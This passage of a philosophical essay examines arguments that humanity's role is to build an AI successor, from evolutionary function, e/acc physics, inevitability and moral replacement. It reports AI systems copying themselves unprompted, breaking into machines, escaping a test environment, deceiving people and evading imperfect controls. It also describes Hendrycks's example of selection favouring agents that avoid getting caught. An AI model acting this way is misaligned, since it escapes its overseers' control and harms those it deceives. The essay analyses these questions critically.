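Both accounts correctly identify pumping blood as the heart's function. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, so hearts exist today because they pump, and pumping is their selected function. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but this is not a selected function because no animal left more offspring because of it. On Cummins's account, pumping is the heart's function because it helps explain how a body gets oxygen to its tissues.

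The accounts differ on the fish whose descendants walked on land. About 375 million years ago, some fish had sturdy, bony fins, which probably helped them push themselves along in shallow water. Those fins later became legs. Fish with sturdy fins survived because of what the fins did for them at the time. Nothing their descendants did millions of years later could have helped them, so the fish were not preparing the way for land animals, even if it looks that way in hindsight. Walking on land became the selected function of legs only after animals had begun to do it and left more offspring as a result. Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the word "exaptation" for a useful feature that natural selection did not build for its current use. Gould's example was the bird's wing, which must have begun as something else, because five per cent of a wing is not enough to fly with.

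On Cummins's account, the fish can have the function after all. If the system is the whole history of vertebrates and the capacity we want to explain is the colonisation of land, the fish made an essential contribution to that capacity.

Human brains reached roughly their present size hundreds of thousands of years ago, but nobody tried to build an AI until the twentieth century, so building AI can't explain why natural selection kept large brains. Gould made the same point about reading and writing, and thought that most of what the brain does is a by-product. He compared these abilities to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces left over when builders set a round dome on four arches. Artists decorated the spandrels with the four evangelists, but the builders didn't create the spaces for that purpose.

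Toolmaking spread because tools helped the people who made them, or their relatives, to survive and have children. A successor that took humanity's place would do the reverse. So even if selection favoured brains that could make tools, and an AI is a tool, it doesn't follow that creating such a successor is humanity's evolutionary role. Similarly, reed warblers have an instinct to feed a gaping chick in their nest, which cuckoos exploit by laying eggs there, but the instinct didn't evolve for feeding cuckoos.

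It is even harder for a whole species to have a selected function. Natural selection would need a population of species in which those that produced smarter successors were copied more often than those that didn't. This could happen if AIs travelled between stars and seeded planets with creatures likely to build more AIs. If this had happened many times before, humans might exist because creatures like them build AIs. Nobody has any evidence that it has happened.

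Wright's account covers design as well as natural selection. A corkscrew's function is to open bottles because somebody made it for that purpose. Likewise, if a god made humans in order to produce a successor, then producing one would be humanity's function, but that claim would rest on theology rather than on the facts of evolution. Smaller groups can have this function more easily. Investors fund AI companies because they build AI, so building AI is part of what those companies are for, just as baking is what a bakery is for. It doesn't follow that building AI is the purpose of humanity.

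Cummins's account can give humans the function of building AI, but it gives them many other functions in the same way. If the system is the history of intelligence on Earth and the capacity is the production of AI, our function is to build AI. In the system that spreads rats around the world, our function is to provide ships, and in the system that warms the climate, it is to burn coal. Cummins tried to limit such cases by saying that a functional analysis is only worth giving when a system does something much more sophisticated than its parts do, but a global economy that heats a planet easily meets that condition. Anyone who picks out AI from this list must already have made the value judgement that AI matters more than rats.

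There is a further difficulty with using Cummins here. People who speak of humanity's role usually mean something that humanity could fail to do. A heart that can't pump is defective on the selected account, because pumping is still what hearts were selected for. On Cummins's account a part has a function only if it can actually make the contribution, so a heart that can't pump simply lacks that function. Likewise, a humanity that never built a successor would not have failed at anything. (Whether a genuine function would give people a reason to act on it is another question.)

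### Does physics favour intelligence?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, looks for a direction in physics, at a deeper level than biology. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), which Guillaume Verdon co-wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, starts from "dissipative adaptation", an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. It takes this to mean that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into more entropy (roughly, disorder). On this view, life spreads because more living things use up free energy faster, so evolution is a special case of the principle. Intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation, because it lets living things spot patterns that lead them to resources. It also treats companies, states and markets as larger intelligences that compete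 in turn, with capitalism directing resources to those that use them best. Verdon and bayeslord want people to help this process along, which they call following the "will of the universe".

England's published work supports much less than this. His 2013 paper on self-replication starts from an established result in statistical physics: the more heat a process releases into its surroundings, the less likely it is to run backwards. From this he derived that if *g* is the rate at which a thing copies itself and *δ* is the rate at which a copy falls apart again, each copying must produce a total entropy of at least ln(*g*/*δ*), in suitable units. A bacterium that multiplies quickly and hardly ever disintegrates must therefore release at least a certain amount of heat. But this minimum does not imply that whatever releases the most heat will come to exist.

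England introduced dissipative adaptation in 2015. An outside source of energy can push a collection of particles over a barrier into a new arrangement, and if the energy then escapes as heat, the particles can't easily return. After many such pushes, they may end up in an arrangement that looks well suited to absorbing energy from that source. Whether they do depends partly on which arrangements are easy to reach. In simulations that England and Jordan Horowitz published in 2017, some randomly assembled mixtures of chemicals reached rare states that drew unusually strongly on an energy source. In a later experiment, Pavel Chvykov, England and colleagues put small robots with flapping arms together in a ring, and the robots settled into orderly patterns of movement in which the flapping jostled them least. So matter driven by outside energy sometimes adapts by absorbing more of it and sometimes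 by settling into a state in which it is disturbed less, but none of these papers concerns intelligence.

Verdon's argument doesn't explain why using more energy should lead to intelligence. A chart by the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, which Chorost reproduces, seems to connect the two, but its order depends on what it leaves out. It ranks things by the energy that flows through each gram of them per second, from galaxies and stars through plants and animals to brains and, at the top, human society. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and weighs about 1.4 kilograms. A lit candle gives out several times as much power and weighs far less, so it would rank well above the brain. Forest fires are also extremely good at turning free energy into entropy. If physics favoured whatever did this fastest, it would favour fires at least as much as minds.

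Beff Jezos and bayeslord also use a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which relates how fast a population's average fitness rises to how much fitness varies within it. They conclude that societies should keep their variety and let markets experiment. But fitness here means success at reproducing, so a population of parasites can become fitter as it evolves to lose its eyes, guts and most of its nervous system.

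Their most appealing argument, which doesn't depend on physics, is that human civilisation would never have emerged if every species among our ancestors had feared the branches that grew out of it. That may be so, but none of those species had a choice, and most of the branches died out. We are descended from the few that survived, so looking back along our own line makes branching seem safer than it was.

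### Would AI continue evolution?

Natural selection could still shape AI even if nothing drives evolution towards it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives the best-known argument that it will. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, none of which requires DNA: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems differ from each other, developers base new ones on old ones, and customers adopt some more than others, so Hendrycks concludes that selection applies to them.

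He supports this with the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. When copies resemble their originals, it reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies each individual leaves and *w̄* is the average of *w*. In words, a trait becomes more common if the individuals that have it leave more copies. Take an imaginary market in which half the AI agents obey the rule "don't break the law" and the other half obey "don't get caught breaking the law", a contrast that Hendrycks uses. Suppose the second kind gets slightly better results, so that firms make 1.2 copies of each for every copy of the first. The covariance is then 0.05 and the average is 1.1, so the share of the second kind rises from 50% to about 54.5% in one round. After ten rounds it is about 86%. Nobody in this market needs to want dishonest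 AIs, and the AIs don't need to want anything either.

Hendrycks expects the most influential AIs to become "selfish", meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others. He thinks this could happen very quickly, since an AI generation might last minutes while a human one lasts decades. But he doesn't think people should welcome it. Larry Page and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber have both spoken of AI's rise as part of a larger cosmic development. Hendrycks finds such views "deeply alarming" and says that many people who hold them seem to confuse evolution with progress and goodness. Evolution can favor harmful traits. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by rivals because doing so helps spread their own genes, and humans inherited an appetite for sugar that makes them ill when food is plentiful. Hendrycks adds that evolution needn't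 be good for the AIs either, since they could end up trapped in arms races that benefit none of them, which matters for anyone who supports the successor for its own sake.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that Hendrycks's conditions are too easy to meet, since dog breeding meets them too and has produced docile animals such as Labradors. They argue that selection makes creatures selfish when it is blind, whereas AI companies choose which systems to keep and mostly want them to be helpful and obedient. Engineers also redesign systems in large leaps and borrow ideas from competitors, so AI has no neat family tree like that of mammals. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs which "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger. They also argue that many older predictions of machines as the next stage of evolution,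 going back to Butler's time, rest on the outdated belief that natural selection drives life towards perfection.

In April 2026 Szathmáry, one of the two founders of the theory of major transitions, published a paper on "evolvable AI" with Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They warn of a new major transition in which such AI "will replace or at least dominate humans", as Szathmáry puts it in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. He regards this transition as something to prevent, and the three want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete human control. They argue that breeding AIs for intelligence might make them harder to control, which breeding cows for milk never did to cows. They also argue that any imperfect control will favour the AIs that evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

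Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that programmers have selected chess computers for ability for decades without making them any harder to control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that some current techniques are moving closer to evolution without human control. Boudry examines the one he considers most innovative, a program called the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly rewrites its own coding agents and keeps the promising ones. Humans still set the coding tests used to choose those agents. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without being told to, and have broken into other machines to do it. They grant that this isn't yet evolution, but say it could lead to it.

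Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that today's AIs have no stake in the outcome. He argues that a gene for deception can spread because deception helps the gene, but a language model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This seems to overlook that developers build new models on those that score well, so if deceiving the testers raises a model's score, the tendency can be passed on. Boudry says elsewhere that companies retrain models when they catch them deceiving people. That is true, but retraining removes only the deception they catch. One reader answered him with the case of an AI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such an escape is not evolution either, because it involves no generations of competing copies, but it does make the feral case easier to imagine.

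Both sides of this dispute are awkward for people who want AI to be evolution's next stage. If Boudry is right, humans choose the traits that AIs have, so evolution isn't responsible for them. If AIs do escape and evolve freely, they will have whatever traits help them spread, and wisdom or kindness will survive only if it does too.

AI could also become part of us. Paul Rainey, who studies the evolution of microbes, has argued since 2023 that humans and AI could merge into a single unit of selection, as two microbes did in the first complex cell. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes a simple way for this to start, in which every child receives an AI whose algorithms come from the child's parents' AIs. Human-AI pairs would then vary, reproduce and pass on their traits as units, so natural selection could act on them. Rainey developed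 the idea with Michael Hochberg in 2025. In Bownds (2025), *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, a short notice of their article, the neuroscientist Deric Bownds highlights a related suggestion that competition between cultures could turn into competition between hybrids of cultures and AI.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, separates three routes. In the first, large AI systems don't reproduce but change the conditions in which people live and have children, which roughly describes today's language models. In the second, AIs form their own lineages and become partners of humans. The third is through inheritance. Rainey also suggests that businesses could begin to reproduce in a similar way. If an AI stored a firm's routines and knowledge, someone could copy it into a new firm, which would resemble its parent. Competition would then favour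 the firms that copied themselves best, and those firms would tend to keep the employees who followed the AI's directions. Rainey acknowledges that all this is speculative. A unit of selection also wouldn't necessarily have one mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more a human–AI pair would need to become a single thinker.

Rainey's biological examples help us judge the role claim because they include creatures that produced a new lineage. Thousands of years ago, cells from one dog's tumour began to spread to other dogs during mating, and they have been evolving ever since as a separate population that lives on dogs. In a biological sense the tumour is a continuation of that dog, but nobody would say that producing it was the dog's role.

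The merged cell is a slightly more hopeful precedent. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees control to the partner that started the merger, and that humans could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate. If that happened, humans could acquire a selected function in relation to AI, which would be to keep the combined organism running. They would acquire it only after many generations of competition between such organisms, so it could not be the reason humans exist now.

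## Would such a role, or an inevitable outcome, be a reason to build a successor?

Even if evolution does lead to a smarter successor, and even if producing one is humanity's function, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to build it. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume noticed that writers on morality would describe what is the case and then, without warning, start describing what ought to be. Hume thought they should give a reason for this step, because a claim about what ought to be adds something new.

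The argument for a successor makes this jump between steps 3 and 4. Getting from "evolution leads to X" to "we ought to bring about X" requires the further premise that people ought to bring about whatever evolution leads to.

If evolution's regular products deserved our help, parasites would deserve it much more than AI. Animals have evolved into parasites more than 200 separate times, whereas advanced technology has appeared once. Yet nobody thinks health workers have neglected a duty to evolution by trying to wipe out the Guinea worm, a parasite that grows up to a metre long inside people and comes out through the skin. Their decades of work cut the number of cases from about 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024.

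The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago killed all the dinosaurs except birds and left room for mammals to spread, so humans probably wouldn't exist without it. But that history would give us no reason to let another one hit. A supporter of building a successor might answer that an asteroid's effects on evolution are unpredictable, while a superintelligence would certainly be more intelligent than we are. That difference is a reason to build one only if greater intelligence is worth having, in which case the reason is the value of intelligence rather than evolution.

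Even a function that did evolve through natural selection doesn't create a duty. Sex exists because it produced offspring, but a couple who use contraception aren't neglecting a duty.

T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, went further in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics". Some of his contemporaries wanted society to copy the struggle for existence and let the weak perish. Huxley answered that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do, and that moral progress depends on combating the "cosmic process" rather than imitating it. The following year he compared civilisation to a garden, which keeps alive plants that would soon die in the wild. Evolution also gave people their affection for their children, as Huxley knew, so opposing evolution is no better as a general rule than following it.

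### If the universe had a purpose

Someone could reply that Hume's gap only matters for plain facts, such as how often parasites evolve, and that a purpose may be different. If the universe exists *for* something and humans have a part in it, refusing that part might be a real failure, like a lifeguard leaving their post. Richard Sutton seems to hold a view like this. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he told a 2025 conference in Edmonton that part of humans' role in the universe is to create intelligent machines, which will design new things in turn.

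Dorobantu (2021), in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, calls this the "midwife proposal" and attributes it to Lovelock and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. On this view, humanity's role is to bring about the intelligence that will fill the universe.

Kurzweil's version rests on his "Law of Accelerating Returns". As *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains, he accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but thinks each one makes possible another that grows more steeply, so that progress as a whole is exponential. He extends this curve back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to the 2040s, when he expects humans to merge with machines. Their intelligence would then spread from Earth and reorganise matter into computers, an outcome Kurzweil calls the destiny of the universe.

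Lovelock believed that the cosmos is fundamentally made of information. He divided the Earth's history by what living things could do with sunlight. Photosynthesis let them store it, and steam engines let humans turn the stored energy into work. He expected intelligent machines to turn sunlight directly into information, and eventually to convert all matter too. By then, humans could enjoy a "peaceful retirement", knowing that they had played their part.

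This sounds a lot like modern Christian theology. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described humankind as evolution becoming conscious of itself, and the Catholic theologian Karl Rahner thought that matter tends to evolve towards spirit. Dorobantu, also a theologian, thinks the likeness is superficial. He prefers the Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae's account, in which humans and God work together to make the world more spiritual so that they can meet in it. The purpose is a loving relationship, which humans can already have, so nothing cleverer has to replace them. Kurzweil and Lovelock don't explain why a universe full of computation would be better than an empty one, or what the successors would do once they had filled it.

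Dorobantu also doubts the science. If the universe favours intelligence and is 13.8 billion years old, other civilisations should have started to fill it by now, but astronomers see no sign of them. Kurzweil answers that we must be the first, and admits that this is very improbable. Dorobantu asks how something that has happened only once in such a vast universe could be typical of it. That is a good objection to a universal drive towards intelligence, though a god might have wanted intelligence to start in only one place. He is less convincing when he cites the second law of thermodynamics, under which total disorder increases, because order can still increase locally, as it does when a plant grows.

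His moral objection is that if spreading intelligence were the ultimate goal, a person's life might be worth only what it contributed to that goal, and refusing to be enhanced could count as wrong. Neither Kurzweil nor Lovelock proposes this. Dorobantu concludes that the midwife proposal belongs to religion rather than science, and that it is less coherent than the Christian ideas it resembles. Non-Christians may disagree with that comparison. But Christians can at least say that our purpose should matter to us because a God who loves us set it, and the midwife proposal includes no such reason.

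Even if someone had designed us for a purpose, we might not be obliged to fulfil it. Suppose a couple have a daughter because they want someone to run the family farm. She may owe them a good deal, but she isn't obliged to become a farmer. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined that humanity's cosmic role was to provide food for passing space travellers. Few people who learned this would accept the role without asking whether it was a good one.

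The midwife proposal therefore depends on several claims. The universe must have a purpose, people must be able to tell that this purpose is the spread of intelligence, and humanity's part in it must be to build an AI rather than, for example, to become wiser. The purpose must also be good, or come from someone we ought to obey, and it must matter more than what people owe each other. Dorobantu adds that the successor must be conscious, since a universe full of mindless machines would not have woken up in any sense, and nobody knows whether machines can be conscious.

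A person who believed all this would still have no reason to hurry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for anyone who wants the universe to contain as many happy lives as possible, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. He was considering the descendants of humans, but a believer in the midwife proposal faces the same trade-off, and a century spent checking that the successor is conscious would be a very short delay by comparison.

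### Sutton's argument from inevitability

Sutton has another argument, which doesn't need a cosmic purpose. In "AI Succession", a talk for a conference in Shanghai in July 2023, he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity, and should not fear it. He gave the argument in four steps when Patel interviewed him in 2025:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
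2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented. Patel accepted all four steps.

Step 1 is true, but countries can agree to ban something without agreeing about much else. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is a harder case, because a country that secretly built a superintelligence might gain an enormous advantage, while one that secretly kept making those chemicals gained very little. But training the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of chips that only a few companies can make, so an agreement might need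 fewer parties than Sutton implies. A permanent ban does seem unlikely, but one that lasted for decades is easier to imagine.

Step 2 mixes up building intelligence and understanding it. Researchers have become very good at building it, but they train today's AI systems rather than designing them part by part, and often can't explain why a system does what it does. This weakens Sutton's case that people should be proud of creating AI. He told Patel that the universe has had three great stages, those of dust, stars and planets with life, and that humans are now starting a fourth, the age of design. He said living things are "replicators", which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas we will understand the intelligence we design. By that standard, current AI is more like something replicated than something designed. Sutton may expect future systems to be different,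 but he wants them to learn from their own experience, which would probably make them harder to understand. In the same interview, he said he was surprised that the chess program AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself, would give up pieces for a long-term advantage.

There is little reason to doubt the technical part of step 3. Human intelligence isn't a natural limit, and AI has already passed it in many fields. But whether researchers stop is also a matter of choice, so step 3 depends on step 1.

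Step 4 fits the history of species well, since chimpanzees survive where humans let them, but it fits human history much less well because the cleverest people seldom run countries. In July 1945, dozens of scientists who had helped develop the atomic bomb petitioned against using it on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, and the petition made no difference. Power also comes from law, money, armies and the loyalty of other people. However, a superintelligence would have a much larger advantage in intelligence than any scientist has over a president, and people might give it power without a struggle. Hendrycks describes how a company could first check its AI's work carefully, then drop the checks after months without a mistake, and later give the AI vague goals, a bank account and authority to hire and fire. Rivals that refused to do the same would lose business. Hendrycks presents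 this story as speculative and far from certain, and he proposes regulation and limits on AI agents to counteract the competition that drives it. If such measures can work, step 4 describes a strong tendency rather than something inevitable.

Even if all four steps hold, they show only that either augmented humans or an AI successor will end up in charge. If augmented humans did, no AI would have taken humanity's place.

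### Should people welcome it, or stop resisting?

Sutton says in the abstract for his talk *The future of AI* that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". But people don't usually embrace things just because they are inevitable. Everyone will die, and most of us still try to delay death and hope it will be painless.

If succession would happen whatever anyone did, nobody could have a duty to prevent it or to bring it about, because their actions wouldn't change the outcome. A researcher who says that succession is inevitable therefore can't also say that it depends on researchers.

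If succession were inevitable, trying to prevent it altogether would be pointless, but people could still try to delay it, or to influence what kind of AI takes over and how it treats them. Sutton agrees that the possibilities include good and bad outcomes. Patel pointed out to him that the Nazis were human, so calling AIs part of humanity wouldn't make it safe to give them power. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over the world anyway, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". Patel answered that someone who wanted change under the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks would bring before supporting them. He was right, since a bad present is a reason to want some change but not just any change. Sutton then agreed that people should try to make the future good, but said they should recognise their limits.

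Sutton also gives reasons for not resisting succession that would apply even if it could be stopped. He told Patel it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way you want, because other people want different futures, which leads to conflict. BetaKit reports that he compares calls to control AI with calls to control speech and attributes both to fear. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat describes a 2023 panel at which Sutton argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and that some might be more like citizens than tools. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. In an interview excerpted by Slashdot, he asked whether parents would want a button that turned their child off for doing the wrong thing.

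If an AI's interests matter morally, this last argument has some force, and we shouldn't switch the AI off lightly. But the argument concerns AIs that already exist. Deciding not to build an AI doesn't wrong it, just as deciding not to have a child doesn't wrong the child. The point about aggression also applies to the people building a superintelligence, since they would be imposing a future on billions of people who may not want it. Sutton accepts that change should be voluntary. If so, people must be able to refuse a successor, which means succession isn't inevitable.

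### How believing it can make it happen

The political scientists Fisher and Severini argue that the belief that AI will inevitably transform society reinforces itself. Anyone who holds it has a reason to try to get there first, and their effort makes the transformation more likely. They trace part of this to the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. In 1983 Vinge asserted that a "singularity", a point beyond which machine intelligence would make human affairs unrecognisable, was coming. Ten years later he added that it would happen because people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines before their competitors did.

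A simple example shows when believing that a technology is inevitable makes a difference. Suppose two companies can each build a dangerous AI or wait. Each values the outcome at 3 if both wait, 2 if it builds alone, 1 if both build and 0 if it waits while the other builds. Let *p* be the probability each company assigns to the other building. The expected value of waiting is then 3(1 − *p*), and the expected value of building is 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Waiting is better only when *p* is below one half. If both companies think the other will probably wait, both wait. If both read that the technology is inevitable and raise *p* to 0.6, both build, as each thought the other probably would.

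The example depends on the companies preferring that both wait. If building alone were worth 4 to them, they would build regardless of what they believed, so changing their beliefs would not stop them. Companies that say they would slow down if everyone else did are claiming to prefer that everyone wait.

The American atomic bomb project, for example, began out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and many scientists joined for that reason. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany wasn't close, but the project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience.

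People building AI make similar arguments today. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution themselves or wait for others to start it. If enough people accept this claim, it will become true. According to Rifat, however, Sutton's own panel agreed that although progress often looks inevitable, history is full of unexpected downturns and individual decisions can matter.

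### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote *The Memetics of AI Successionism* in October 2025 to explain why such ideas spread, whether or not they are true. He starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. AI developers feel it partly because they want to be the heroes but are building something they think may be dangerous. Kulveit also traces the dissonance to sadness about becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, not wanting to be on the losing side of history, and centuries of experience that have taught people that technology makes life better.

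An idea that relieves all of this should spread easily. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, the engineers are heroes, their work follows the direction of history, and the future will be good. Kulveit thinks nobody needs to invent such an ideology deliberately, because people keep recombining old ideas and repeating the versions that make them feel better. The old ideas he lists include contempt for humans as "dumb apes", the thought that AIs are our children, accusations of speciesism, and claims that history has an inevitable direction.

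This is plausible, but Kulveit offers quotations rather than a survey or an experiment, and his theory is hard to test. Sutton, for example, told BetaKit that fears of AI disaster are overblown, so he shouldn't feel much of the conflict meant to make successionism attractive. Kulveit could answer that Sutton's view is itself a way to relieve the conflict, since he lists "the risk is not that high" among the stories people tell themselves for that purpose. But a theory that fits both people who accept the danger and people who deny it doesn't predict much. Researchers could still test one of his claims, that the pressure is greater for people closer to the work. They could check whether AI developers are more likely to be successionists than people who know as much about AI but don't build it.

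Even if Kulveit is right about why people believe in successionism, it could still be true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and benzene is a ring even though dreams are a poor source of chemistry. Someone could also explain fear of AI unflatteringly, by saying that people enjoy feeling they have seen a danger everyone else has missed. If such explanations refuted beliefs, they would refute Kulveit's too. He says he thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he puts his arguments for that in an appendix.

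Kulveit's account can change how much weight we give to other people's agreement. If AI developers would find successionism attractive whether or not it was true, its popularity among them is little evidence for it. Their arguments still need answering, and his account gives us a reason to check most carefully the steps that cast the person arguing as a hero.

One argument in his appendix does bear on whether successionists are right. He says they often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then proceed as if they had defended the much bolder claim that the forms we are likely to get if nobody intervenes are good. A person could accept the modest claim and still want to wait until humanity is wiser before deciding. Sutton's four steps don't support the bolder claim either, because they are only about who ends up with power.

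## Could an artificial successor be worth more than humanity?

The best argument for a successor is moral rather than evolutionary. If people could create beings whose lives went far better than human lives, perhaps they ought to leave the world to those beings.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 article in the journal *Bioethics*, gives a careful version of the argument:

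1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, emotion and creativity.
2. It will be fairly easy to build them without humanity's worst flaws, such as ageing and cruelty.
3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
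4. The land, energy and materials that support humans would do more good supporting artificial beings.
5. Humanity could die out without great cost to anyone alive.

He concludes that once all this is possible, people should bring about human extinction. Each generation could have fewer children until no humans remained, and the last people would have their artificial offspring for company. He doesn't propose killing anyone or overriding people's wishes. He leaves open whether this is a duty, calling it only "the good and decent thing" for the species to do.

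Step 2 is less plausible than it once seemed. Shiller supposed that engineers could choose an artificial mind's character and make it wise, loyal and emotionally stable. Today's companies can't choose so freely, and some of their AI systems deceive people even though the companies wanted them to be honest. Engineers may solve this problem, but it no longer looks easy.

Shiller defends step 3 at length. Suppose a country keeps burning coal because it is cheap. Over two centuries this changes where people work and whom they meet, so different children are born than if it had switched to solar power. The people who live with the resulting floods in 2200 can't complain that the coal made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Most of us still think the country acts wrongly, which suggests that we care how well future lives go, whoever lives them. Shiller argues that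 the same concern should count in favour of making future lives better. He adds that almost every large policy has some bad effects in the far future, so unless the good effects count too, hardly any large policy would be acceptable.

Many philosophers would object that there is no reason to create a happy being for its own sake, although there is a reason not to create a miserable one. An AI that nobody builds misses nothing, but neither does a human whom nobody conceives. The objection therefore applies equally to possible humans and possible AIs, which leaves the wishes of people alive today to decide between them. Most of those people presumably want there to be more humans.

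Step 4 depends on efficiency. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have written that if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when resources are scarce. That would be 120 times as much life for the same energy. The comparison is hypothetical, however, and nobody knows how much computing a conscious digital mind would need.

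Step 5 is doubtful because people care what happens after they die. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagined a world in which everyone alive lives out a normal life but no more babies are born. He thought most people would lose heart and see much less point in curing cancer or writing novels. If so, even a gentle extinction would greatly harm the living. Shiller could answer that AIs would carry on this work. John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that AIs could carry on after us in this way and make our own lives more meaningful. But people could create artificial offspring for that benefit and still have children.

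Shiller also considers three other objections, one of which is that imperfection gives human life its depth. He answers that engineers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections were good for them, and that humans are very unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery already. Parents don't generally teach their children to manage money badly, for example, so that they will appreciate being solvent later.

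Others would rather improve humans than replace them. Shiller thinks starting from scratch would be easier and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller replies that artificial beings could vary far more than humans, and that people could keep "a token number" of humans in small communities. He doesn't say who would run these communities, but if the artificial beings did, the communities would be human zoos.

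Shiller challenges doubters to name something valuable in humanity that nobody could replace. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had a possible answer, in an essay on conservatism that wasn't about AI. He thought people have a reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if they could swap it for something somewhat better. A museum, for example, wouldn't burn a Vermeer to get two slightly finer paintings. This reason makes replacing humanity harder to justify, but Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh it, so a lot depends on how much better the successor would be.

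### What would make a successor worthy?

Dan Faggella defines a worthy successor as one that you would gladly prefer to determine the future of life. You would want such a successor by definition, but the definition doesn't specify what to build. Faggella named two required traits at a symposium in San Francisco in 2025, some months before the New York one: consciousness and "autopoiesis". Biologists use "autopoiesis" for a living cell's ability to keep producing itself, but Faggella uses it more broadly for the ability to keep evolving and to generate new kinds of experience.

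Faggella wants this ability because he thinks most of the value that could exist is still undiscovered. He often speaks of "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. He takes the word from Spinoza, who used it for a thing's power to act and persist. Faggella thinks humans have some of this power and a successor might have vastly more. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, he suggests that AI could experience bliss, and create forms of moral value, that humans could never dream of.

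In an argument for handing decisions over to AI, the research organisation Forethought makes the related claim that a future in which AI locked in roughly current human values would probably miss almost all possible value. History gives this some support, since a future locked in by the best-educated Europeans of 1700 would probably have kept slavery. But people turned against slavery through argument and rebellion, without being replaced, so the example is a better argument for letting values change than for creating a successor.

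Autopoiesis seems valuable only in something conscious. Influenza viruses keep evolving new strains, but that variety doesn't seem to make the world better. A conscious and endlessly inventive AI could also be cruel, so consciousness and autopoiesis together are not enough to make a good successor. Faggella accepts that some successions would be bad, and in *AI After Us*, he and Robert Wright (2026) discussed which ones to avoid.

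Martin Rees seems to require only that a successor be conscious. The summary of his interview with Faggella presents him as thinking that losing our species would be a smaller tragedy than wasting the chance of a far more diverse future. In his book *On the Future* (2018), Rees wrote that a future dominated by machines without consciousness would seem bleak, but that if they were conscious, he saw no reason why we shouldn't welcome their dominance. But conscious machines might be vicious, and their consciousness would then be no more reason to step aside for them than it was for human dictators.

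In an interview excerpted by The Marginalian (2017), Rees also said he hopes our successors will understand the world better than we do. That hope is separate from his condition about consciousness, because a machine could work out the laws of physics without experiencing anything.

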